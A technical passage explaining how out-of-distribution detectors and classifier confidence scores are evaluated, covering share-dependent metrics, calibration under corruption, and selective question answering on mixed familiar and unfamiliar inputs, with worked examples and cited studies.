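| Error rate on accepted inputs | 4.4% | 8.3% | 32% |

The fraction of alarms that are right is the detector's precision. With TPR for the fraction of OOD inputs caught and FPR for the fraction of ID inputs flagged, it equals

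δ·TPR / (δ·TPR + (1 − δ)·FPR).

At a 1% share, the detector misses 40 inputs, but eight of every nine alarms are false, and someone has to check them. At 50%, nearly all its alarms are correct, but it lets through 2,000 wrong answers. An engineer who had tested only at 50% would probably expect reliable alarms, but at a 1% share most of them would be false.

A poorly set threshold also does more harm when shifts are rare. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that every flagged input requires a review, and calls a detector unusable in production if its false-alarm rate doubles unnoticed. At a 1% share, an increase in that rate from 5% to 10% would cut the precision in the example from 11% to about 6%.

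### Which measures change with the share

Two of the most common measures, FPR95 and AUROC, do not change with the share of OOD inputs, so they show none of these effects. FPR95 is 40% in every column of the table because the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs whatever the mixture. AUROC would be 0.91 in all three cases if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the two rates behind AUROC as the fraction of ID inputs flagged and the fraction of OOD inputs flagged. Each rate is computed within its own group, so the relative size of the groups does not affect AUROC.

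Estimates become noisier as the share of OOD inputs falls. At a 1% share, the test set has 100 OOD inputs, so a measured FPR95 of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. At a 50% share, the margin is below 2 points.

AUROC and FPR95 are independent of the share only if an input's score doesn't depend on the other inputs. Some adaptive detectors don't meet this condition because they compare each new input with a growing list of earlier inputs that looked OOD. When a batch contains no OOD inputs, such a detector may add the most unusual ID inputs to the list and then rate similar inputs as more likely to be OOD. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that this lowered AUROC by 0.163, compared with the same detector without updates, in streams where OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts. The paper calls such streams the standard regime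 of production monitoring. A benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs in every batch would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

Precision depends directly on the share of OOD inputs. So does the area under the precision-recall curve, **AUPR**, which averages precision as the threshold loosens and the detector catches more OOD inputs. In the earlier example, the ID inputs have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the OOD inputs have scores of 0.3 and 0.9. As the threshold drops from the highest score, precision is 1 at the first OOD input and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.83. If we replace each ID input with ten copies, AUROC stays at 5/6, but ten ID inputs now rank above the second OOD input. Precision there falls to 2/12, and AUPR drops to 0.58.

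An uninformative detector has an AUPR of about δ, so the AUPR from guessing also changes with δ. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), an early paper on training detectors with example outliers, used one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so guessing gives about 0.17. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, pairs each anomalous score with a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. One of its detectors reached an AUPR of 0.53, which is hardly better than guessing on that benchmark but would be excellent on a test set with a 1% share of shifted inputs.

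AUPR depends on the share of OOD inputs, and researchers handle this in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detectors for data such as transaction networks, reports AUPR separately for OOD shares of 10% and 50%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, computes AUPR once with OOD inputs as the positive class and once with ID inputs, then takes the harmonic mean. The mean reflects how well a detector identifies both groups, but it still depends on the OOD share, so reporting AUPR separately for each share seems better.

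The graph survey also includes a method whose modest AUROC, 61% on nodes from unknown classes, hides that it is almost useless as a detector. At the threshold that kept 95% of the familiar nodes, it accepted 91.6% of the unknown ones. About 63% of its alarms would be right if unknown nodes made up half the inputs, as in that test, but fewer than 2% would be right if they made up 1%.

Accuracy at telling ID from OOD inputs also depends on the share, and it can be misleading. In the 1% column, the example detector classifies 94.7% of the inputs correctly, while a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly.

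AURC depends on the share of OOD inputs because that share affects the classifier's error rate. At full coverage, the risk equals the classifier's overall error rate, whichever detector ranks the inputs. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ID inputs and all OOD inputs, this rate is 6% at a 1% OOD share, 14.5% at 10% and 52.5% at 50%. Jaeger and colleagues interpret AURC as a direct measure of the rate of silent failures, but this interpretation applies only to the mixture in the test set. AURC values from test sets with different OOD shares are therefore not comparable.

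Changing the share of OOD inputs can change which detector works best. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested this with classifiers for 200 classes of ImageNet photographs. They varied the familiar fraction, which they call α, and measured the average loss from accepted errors. When most inputs were ID, the highest class probability worked best. As the OOD share grew, scores designed for OOD detection improved relative to it. Two of these scores clearly outperformed it on very different images, such as textures and colonoscopy frames, but they never did on images closer to the training classes.

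The error counts in the example help explain the reversal. At a 1% share, about 376 of the 416 accepted errors are mislabelled ID inputs, so a score that flags doubtful ID predictions has the advantage. At 50%, 2,000 of the 2,190 accepted errors are OOD inputs. Testing at several shares can therefore reveal a failure or a change in ranking, but only if the measure depends on the share.

### What an average conceals

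A batch detector's average over several shares and strengths can look respectable even if the detector fails whenever either is low. Suppose that weak, medium and strong corruption put clean and shifted scores 0.05, 0.3 and 0.9 apart. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, a single KS test needs a gap of about 0.061. The expected gaps are:

| Corruption | 10% shifted | 50% shifted | 100% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
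| Weak | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.03 | **0.15** | **0.3** |
| Strong | **0.09** | **0.45** | **0.9** |

Only the five gaps in bold exceed the critical value. If the test always detects those five and misses the other four, its average detection rate is 56%. A test that detected every kind of shift slightly more than half the time would have the same average. In practice the two tests are very different, because the first never detects weak corruption, however long the engineer waits. Adding a second, even stronger corruption to the benchmark would raise the average to 67% without improving the detector.

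Rabanser and colleagues broke down their average detection rates by the share of images shifted and, separately, by the strength of the shift. At 1,000 images, the softmax-based test detected 40% of small shifts, 66% of medium ones and 96% of large ones. Neither breakdown gives the rate for small shifts that affect few images. That combination is the hardest to detect, and it may be the first to appear when a camera slowly gets dirty.

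Averages over the shares are misleading for per-input detectors too. The example detector's precision averages 53% over the three shares but is 11% at the lowest share. A tester who wants a single figure should weight the shares by how often they are likely to occur, which an equally weighted average almost certainly doesn't do.

### Measures that take the threshold into account

Even a complete table of AUROC values leaves out the threshold, which an engineer has to choose before knowing what inputs will arrive. The version of FPR95 that sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs makes this choice look easier than it is, because the threshold can change for each OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that a test should use one threshold for all OOD datasets, as a deployed system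 must.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (**AUTC**), which requires suspicion scores between 0 and 1. The tester plots the fraction of ID inputs flagged and the fraction of OOD inputs missed against the threshold, then averages the areas under the two curves. A perfect detector with complete separation gets 0 and a random one gets 0.5. Two imaginary detectors illustrate how AUTC differs from AUROC. The detector with the worse AUROC (98.5% against 99.0%) has the better AUTC (20.9% against 27.1%), because its ID and OOD scores are further apart and the exact threshold matters less.

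The definition simplifies. The first area equals the average score of the ID inputs, and the second equals 1 minus the average score of the OOD inputs, so

AUTC = (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2.

AUTC therefore measures only the distance between two averages and can fail to reveal a small group of OOD inputs with very low scores. Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. For the three ID and two OOD scores in the earlier example, AUTC is 0.32. Halving every score raises it to 0.41, even though halving the threshold as well would produce the same alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUTC. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, also stresses that the choice of threshold is critical in real applications.

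AUTC has another limitation here, which is that it doesn't depend on the shifted share either. Error rates at a fixed threshold are more useful because anyone can combine them with a share. For example, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a confidence-based detector, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data. They tried one threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images and another that balanced the two error rates on CIFAR-100. Applied to 10,000 inputs, their published rates give:

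| Threshold | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs missed | At a 1% share | At a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of ID inputs | 5% | 50.9% | 495 false alarms, 51 misses | 250 false alarms, 2,546 misses |
| Balanced on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 17.0% | 1,936 false alarms, 17 misses | 978 false alarms, 850 misses |

The second threshold produces about 42 extra false alarms for each additional OOD input it catches when the OOD share is 1%, but less than half a false alarm when the share is 50%. If a false alarm and a missed OOD input are equally bad, the first threshold is better below a share of about 30% and the second is better above it.

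Choosing between them requires an estimate of the share. Xia and Bouganis note that engineers can decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error, but cannot control the share and usually know little about it. Unlabelled data offers limited help. Zhang and colleagues use it to estimate a detector's performance by measuring how far apart the ID and OOD groups of scores appear to be. When they varied the ratio of ID to OOD inputs from 1:100 to 100:1, the estimate tracked the true performance well between 1:10 and 10:1 but less well outside that range, so it is less reliable when OOD inputs are very rare.

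## Why do classifiers stay confident on inputs they get wrong?

A classifier can assign as much confidence to a wrong answer as to a right one, partly because of how the scores are calculated and partly because of what classifiers learn. This is a common problem for per-input detectors that use confidence, because no threshold can separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs that have the same scores.

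### Five confidence scores

A neural classifier first produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all classes j.

The main confidence scores all start from these numbers:

| Score | Formula | A familiar input should have |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (maximum softmax probability) | max p_k | a high value |
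| Maximum logit | max z_k | a high value |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | a low value |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_k) | a low value |
| Ensemble probability | highest class probability after averaging over M networks | a high value |

*SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors, traces the highest class probability to Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2017 and the energy score to Liu and colleagues in 2020.

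Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier has a third class, wolf, and assigns a photograph of an ape logits of 4 for ape, 1 for bear and 0 for wolf. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. The highest class probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the energy is −log 58.3, or −4.07. The maximum logit is 4 and the entropy is 0.27.

Now suppose a meerkat gets logits of 1, −2 and −3. Each is 3 lower than before, but the highest class probability is still 0.94 and the entropy is still 0.27. The energy rises to −1.07 and the maximum logit falls to 1, so a detector that uses either score might flag the meerkat.

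An ensemble helps if its networks disagree. For example, three networks might assign the meerkat probabilities of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.15, 0.75) for ape, bear and wolf. Each network is fairly confident in its prediction, but the averages are 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27, so the ensemble has low confidence. If all three had predicted "ape" with a probability of 0.95, the ensemble's confidence would also be 0.95.

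### Softmax compares only the known classes

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_ape) gives

p_ape = 1 / (1 + exp(z_bear − z_ape) + exp(z_wolf − z_ape)).

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a classifier with the classes ape, bear and wolf, the output for "ape" is the probability that the picture shows an ape, given that it shows one of those three animals. The formula has no term for "none of these", and with three classes the highest probability cannot fall below one third.

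*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, describes this as a zero-sum competition that can inflate confidence on OOD inputs. As an alternative, it tests a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, computed as 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)). With the logits above, the highest output would be 0.98 for the ape and 0.73 for the meerkat.

Changing the formula doesn't help if the logits are misleading. The network's earlier layers convert the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes each logit from them. Training rewards features that distinguish the known classes from each other. If an upright posture is enough to distinguish apes from bears and wolves, a meerkat standing upright may get an ape logit of 4, and then every score in the table looks normal.

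A classifier can be more confident on an unfamiliar input than on a real example of the class it predicts. If the network's last layer has no bias terms, doubling every feature doubles every logit. Logits of 4, 1 and 0, for example, become 8, 2 and 0, which raises the highest class probability from 0.94 to 0.997 and lowers the energy from −4.07 to −8.00. A detector using either score would therefore rate the input with doubled features as more familiar than the original.

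### Confidence under corruption in 2019

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the tester groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier labels 600 noisy images with mean confidence 0.95 and gets 75% right, and labels another 400 with mean confidence 0.60 and gets 50% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.16.

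The best-known study of calibration under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities to the test images, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. They corrupted every image in each version, so the strength of the shift varied but the shifted share δ stayed at 1.

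One study compared a single network with several ways of improving its probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T, chosen on clean validation images. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a highest class probability of 0.74 instead of 0.94. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions from many runs. The ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

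Accuracy fell as the corruption grew, whichever method they used, and calibration error rose because confidence did not fall as fast. The quartiles of ECE over the shifted versions were:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
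| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the median error by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. A temperature that suits clean images is too low once heavy corruption has lowered the accuracy. The ensemble cut the upper quartile by 62% and had the highest accuracy under shift, although dropout had a slightly lower median error.

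Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption than the originals, so size alone was probably not the reason. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the computation and storage of a single network.

The ensemble's advantage did not hold for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. The researchers simulated shift by replacing category values at random. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for a single network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 after temperature scaling, so recalibrating on clean data made calibration worse. Most methods trained on MNIST digits also gave confident answers to images from notMNIST, a dataset of entirely new classes.

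Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a better detector. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier that always answers with the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every input. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling changes the confidence values but not their order, so AUROC, FPR95 and AURC stay the same.

### What newer vision models do

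Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer ImageNet models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones and found that the newer models were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of clean images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. As corruption grew, the newer models' ECE fell while the older models' ECE rose. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

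This does not mean that the newer models assign low confidence to their errors under shift. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 86% and a mean confidence of 77% on clean images, and heavy blur lowers these to 60% and 58%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because confidence falls less than accuracy. Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation, that shift still raises confidence relative to accuracy but these models start out underconfident.

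Recalibration on clean images can remove that margin. If it added 9 points to the classifier's confidence everywhere, confidence on blurred images would be 67%, or 7 points too high. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth corruption level and 0.034 at the fifth. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images, calibration error again rose with classification error, as in the older pattern. This suggests that the favourable results depend on extensive pretraining on similar pictures.

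Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and locations. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembling improved calibration for both. Adding some unrelated texture photographs to the calibration images also improved single models' calibration under shift, even for medical classifiers. However, this often made ensembles' calibration worse, and it sometimes worsened single models' calibration on ID data.

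Two studies suggest that the problem persists in other large models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in four pretrained models for satellite images, the change in ECE at the highest corruption level was 0.05 to 0.16 more favourable with ensembles than with temperature scaling. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and sound. Their confidence fell far more slowly than their accuracy as corruption increased, and ECE ranged from 12% to 26%. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, six of the eight models stayed at or near 100% confidence at every level of corruption.

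### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Confidence scores, however well calibrated, measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class is right. An OOD detector needs to measure doubt about whether the input came from the training distribution at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a classifier only on the known classes does not require it to learn the second quantity, so no formula applied to its outputs can recover it reliably.

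An ID input can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier can reasonably split its probability between labels. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from new classes, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

An OOD input can also look unambiguous to a classifier. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence had almost the same distribution on the dogs as on real trucks. ImageNet classifiers were similarly confident about photographs of striped textures, and confidence scores detected these about as well as guessing. Over 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, detectors that used the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so they accepted about two thirds of the OOD inputs.

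The same happened with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on ID sentence pairs. The FPR95 of the highest class probability was 95.6% for pairs written about image captions and 82.6% for pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so BART may have judged many of them correctly, and its confidence on them was not necessarily misplaced.

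### Feature scores have a related weakness

A detector can skip the logits and examine the features directly. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features h are from the nearest class average μ_c:

d = min (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), taken over the known classes c.

The matrix Σ describes how features vary together within classes, so a deviation adds less to the distance in directions where ID inputs vary a lot. A larger distance is stronger evidence that an input is out-of-distribution.

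Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had only needed features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'.

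Li and colleagues estimated how much of this error any feature score could avoid by training an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the groups on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. An ordinary detector is even less likely to find them without OOD examples.

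A second experiment showed that detectors also fail to use information that the features contain. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, keeping whichever number worked best for each OOD dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the components chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of new-class photographs, made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. An engineer would therefore need to know which OOD inputs to expect before choosing the components.

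*One Model, Many Behaviors* supports the distinction between the two kinds of doubt by showing that a score can measure one well and the other hardly at all. GRAM, a score based on statistics from layers throughout the network, separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 89.7%, whether or not the classifier had labelled the ID images correctly. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on ID images was 50.0%, no better than chance. The highest class probability separated misclassified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of only 67.7%, far below its figure for correctly classified ones.

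These results concern per-input detectors. If the network labels every dog "cat" with high confidence, no single score can identify the dogs, but a batch detector may still detect that "cat" predictions have become too common.

### The remedies and their limits

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about example outliers. It adds a second term to the training loss:

L = (loss on ID examples) + α × (loss on outliers, with 1/K as the target probability for every class).

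Li and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using other photographs as the outliers and α = 0.5. It improved detection on most new-class datasets but not on MNIST digits, which looked very different from the outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images, so an engineer who mainly expects noise or a new camera could get more errors.

Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It assigned bottles and cans to "other" but could not do so accurately for hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

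Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles improve calibration and accuracy under many shifts. Li and colleagues object that ensembles measure uncertainty about which model is right, which shrinks as training data accumulates. With unlimited in-distribution data, every network in the ensemble would agree, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues tested this idea on a three-class problem, treating only the network's last layer as uncertain. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single model.

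This experiment is weaker evidence against ordinary ensembles than the argument implies. Networks trained from different starting weights can learn different features, while versions of one last layer all use the same features. In Ovadia and colleagues' image experiments, methods that varied only the last layer did worse under shift than a single ordinary network, and full ensembles did best. Still, the argument shows why adding ID data may not make an ensemble a better detector.

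Hybrid scores combine features with logits because each might catch what the other misses. Li and colleagues built a simple one by adding the normalised Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability. It helped some models on textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. Logits are calculated from features, so if a dog and a cat have the same features, combining the two scores adds nothing.

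Larger pretrained models help. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector using the highest class probability accepted 83.2% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model. On textures, the share fell from 71.0% to 48.0%. But even with the largest model, the linear oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Some gains from pretraining also need careful interpretation, because ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some of the best models had already trained on.

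Higher accuracy also does not guarantee better detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, average detection improved with accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.2%, then declined slightly as more elaborate training raised accuracy further. For example, mixing training images together narrowed the range of maximum logits and increased the overlap between ID and OOD scores. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenOOD v1.5* that altering the training images generally helped detection, so the effect probably depends on the training method and the detector.

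In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 ImageNet validation images that belong to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes, although the original annotators had assigned them to one. These images are unusually hard to detect, even for large models. With the best of 21 detection scores, EVA02-L, a large vision model, had an FPR95 of 65.0% on them, compared with 1.2% on an easy set of plants. DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters, still had an FPR95 of 64.4%. For six of the eight classifiers tested, the best score was a version of the Mahalanobis distance, often only slightly ahead of the next best.

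Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested a remedy that tackles the closed list of classes directly. Models that match images with text can compare a picture with the names of unfamiliar things as well as with the known classes. The score is the share of the picture's total similarity that goes to the known names:

s = Σ a(known names) / (Σ a(known names) + Σ a(other names)),

where a measures similarity and a low s is suspicious. A language model supplied about 20 close relatives of each known class as the other names. Across eight models, this reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 77.8%, with the best confidence scores, to 58.6%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the correct names instead, the figure was 13.8%. These models could therefore recognise most of the unfamiliar images, but only if somebody had guessed in advance what they would show.

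### Where simple scores still work

Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple scores such as the highest class probability remain highly competitive on OOD benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and found none that was best on every dataset. The argument about label uncertainty proves that some errors are unavoidable, but how often they occur depends on the inputs. A confidence score may do well if unfamiliar inputs share few features with the known classes.

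The objection also matters less under covariate shift, where the engineer may only want to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Uncertainty about the label is then the right thing to measure, and the highest class probability measures it far better than GRAM does.

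## What goes wrong when familiar and unfamiliar inputs share one confidence threshold?

The highest class probability can separate right answers from wrong ones when inputs are all familiar or all unfamiliar, but fail when the two are mixed. A per-input detector applies one threshold to every input, which works only if a given level of confidence corresponds to about the same accuracy on both kinds. Batch detectors don't have this problem because they set no threshold on single inputs.

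Suppose a model answers ten questions, five about encyclopedia articles like those in its training data and five about news reports, which are new to it:

| Source | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.50 |
| News | 0.95 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.20 |

Within each source, every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC for telling right from wrong is 1. When the sources are pooled, the right answer has the higher confidence in only 19 of the 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC drops to 0.76. An engineer who knew the source could accept encyclopedia answers above 0.55 and news answers above 0.90, which would keep all five right answers and no wrong ones. With one threshold, the engineer would have to accept three wrong answers to keep all five right ones, or answer only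 two questions to avoid every error.

The model's average confidence is only slightly lower on the news questions (0.68 against 0.70), but its accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. Recalibrating with a single increasing function can't fix this, because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers by confidence. The detector needs a signal other than confidence to distinguish the two sources.

### A question-answering model on mixed questions

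In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured this effect in a real model. They trained the language model BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. The unfamiliar questions came from five other datasets, which include news, trivia and multi-step reasoning questions. Each test set combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one other dataset, so the shifted share δ was 0.5. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other datasets.

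The model's confidence did not fall enough to match its lower accuracy on questions from outside SQuAD. Among answers with a confidence of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it didn't. The SQuAD figure is above 60% because the test accepts several phrasings of an answer, while the training data gives only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one phrasing, confidence matched accuracy on SQuAD but was still too high on the other datasets.

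As a remedy, they trained a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and it used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. To imitate an engineer who can foresee some unfamiliar questions but not all, they trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, then tested it on a mixture that included a different one. Five datasets give 20 such ordered pairs. The table shows the average share of questions that each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy:

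| Method | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, after also training BERT on 2,000 unfamiliar questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both kinds | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
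| Calibrator that also uses the dropout runs | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator's gain came almost entirely from familiar questions. The published averages imply that, at 80% accuracy, raw confidence accepted about 2,380 familiar questions from SQuAD and 1,480 unfamiliar ones, while the calibrator accepted about 3,030 and 1,450. Many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions pass a raw-confidence threshold, so it has to be set high to reach 80% accuracy, and it then also rejects SQuAD answers that were probably right.

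More than two thirds of the gain at 80% accuracy appeared even when the calibrator was trained only on SQuAD questions. Passage length may be part of the reason. Without it, the coverage of the calibrator trained on both kinds of question fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Kamath and colleagues note that passage length differs greatly between the datasets, so the calibrator can use it as a rough indicator of a question's source and, in effect, apply a different threshold to each dataset.

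Kamath and colleagues then varied the share of SQuAD questions from all to none. At both ends, the calibrator and raw confidence had nearly the same area under the risk-coverage curve. The calibrator had a clear advantage only when the test set was mixed. A tester who evaluated the model on SQuAD alone and then on news questions alone would have found raw confidence adequate both times. Because the calibrator's training mixture changed along with the test mixture, the results don't show how a calibrator trained on equal shares would do if unfamiliar questions made up only 1% of the inputs.

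The outlier detector in the first row had the same design and training data as the calibrator, but Kamath and colleagues trained it to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers. It did much worse than raw confidence. The model can answer many unfamiliar questions, so a detector that rejects them discards correct answers.

All these coverage figures are probably somewhat low because the scoring was strict. When Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of the calibrator's most confident mistakes on trivia questions, 62% were acceptable answers that differed from the official phrase.

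### Questions written to defeat the model

Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, ran a similar test on models that answer questions about pictures. They mixed familiar questions from a standard dataset, VQA v2, with unfamiliar ones from AdVQA, for which people deliberately wrote questions that such models get wrong. The unfamiliar questions made up 10%, 33%, 50% or 66% of each mixture.

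Besides raw confidence, they tested a selector, a small network that reads the model's internal representations of the picture, question and answer and predicts whether the answer is right. A selector can learn little from the model's own training questions if the model has memorised the answers. Dancette and colleagues therefore split the training data into ten parts and trained ten extra models, each without one part. Each extra model then answered the questions it had not seen, and the selector learned from those successes and failures. For their largest model, OFA-Large, the share of questions answered was:

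| Score | Familiar only, 1% risk | 10% unfamiliar, 1% risk | Familiar only, 5% risk | 10% unfamiliar, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 16.3% | 1.3% | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Selector trained on the model's own answers | 31.5% | 22.7% | 58.8% | 50.3% |
| Selector trained on the ten extra models' answers | 32.9% | 25.4% | 59.4% | 51.1% |

Adding 10% difficult questions lowered the model's accuracy by only 3 points, from 77.8% to 74.8%. But it nearly eliminated the questions the model could answer at 1% risk using a raw confidence threshold. A risk of 1% allows ten errors per thousand answers, so a few dozen wrong answers with very high confidence are enough to reach the limit. The same errors matter much less at 5% risk. When two thirds of the questions were difficult, however, the model could answer fewer than 2% of all questions using raw confidence, even at 5% risk, and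 about 10% using the selector.

The result at 10% is probably a severe case, because its unfamiliar questions were written to make models fail, unlike ordinary unfamiliar questions. This may also explain why Dancette and colleagues disagree with Kamath and colleagues about whether it helps to train a selector on other unfamiliar questions. When Dancette and colleagues added such questions to the training data, coverage at 1% risk went from 19.0% to 18.5%. Adding outlier scores to the selector's inputs also made little difference. In the text experiments, the extra training data helped most when the known and unknown datasets resembled each other, and questions written to defeat a model may not resemble any ordinary dataset.

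All of these coverage figures assume that the tester picks the best threshold after seeing the test set. To imitate real use, Dancette and colleagues also set the threshold on familiar questions and kept that threshold for the mixtures. They gave each right answer up to 1 point, each wrong answer −100 and each refusal 0. When 10% of the questions were unfamiliar, OFA-Large averaged 0.10 points per question with the better selector and −0.02 with raw confidence. When a third or more were unfamiliar, every method scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

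### Language models in 2025 and 2026

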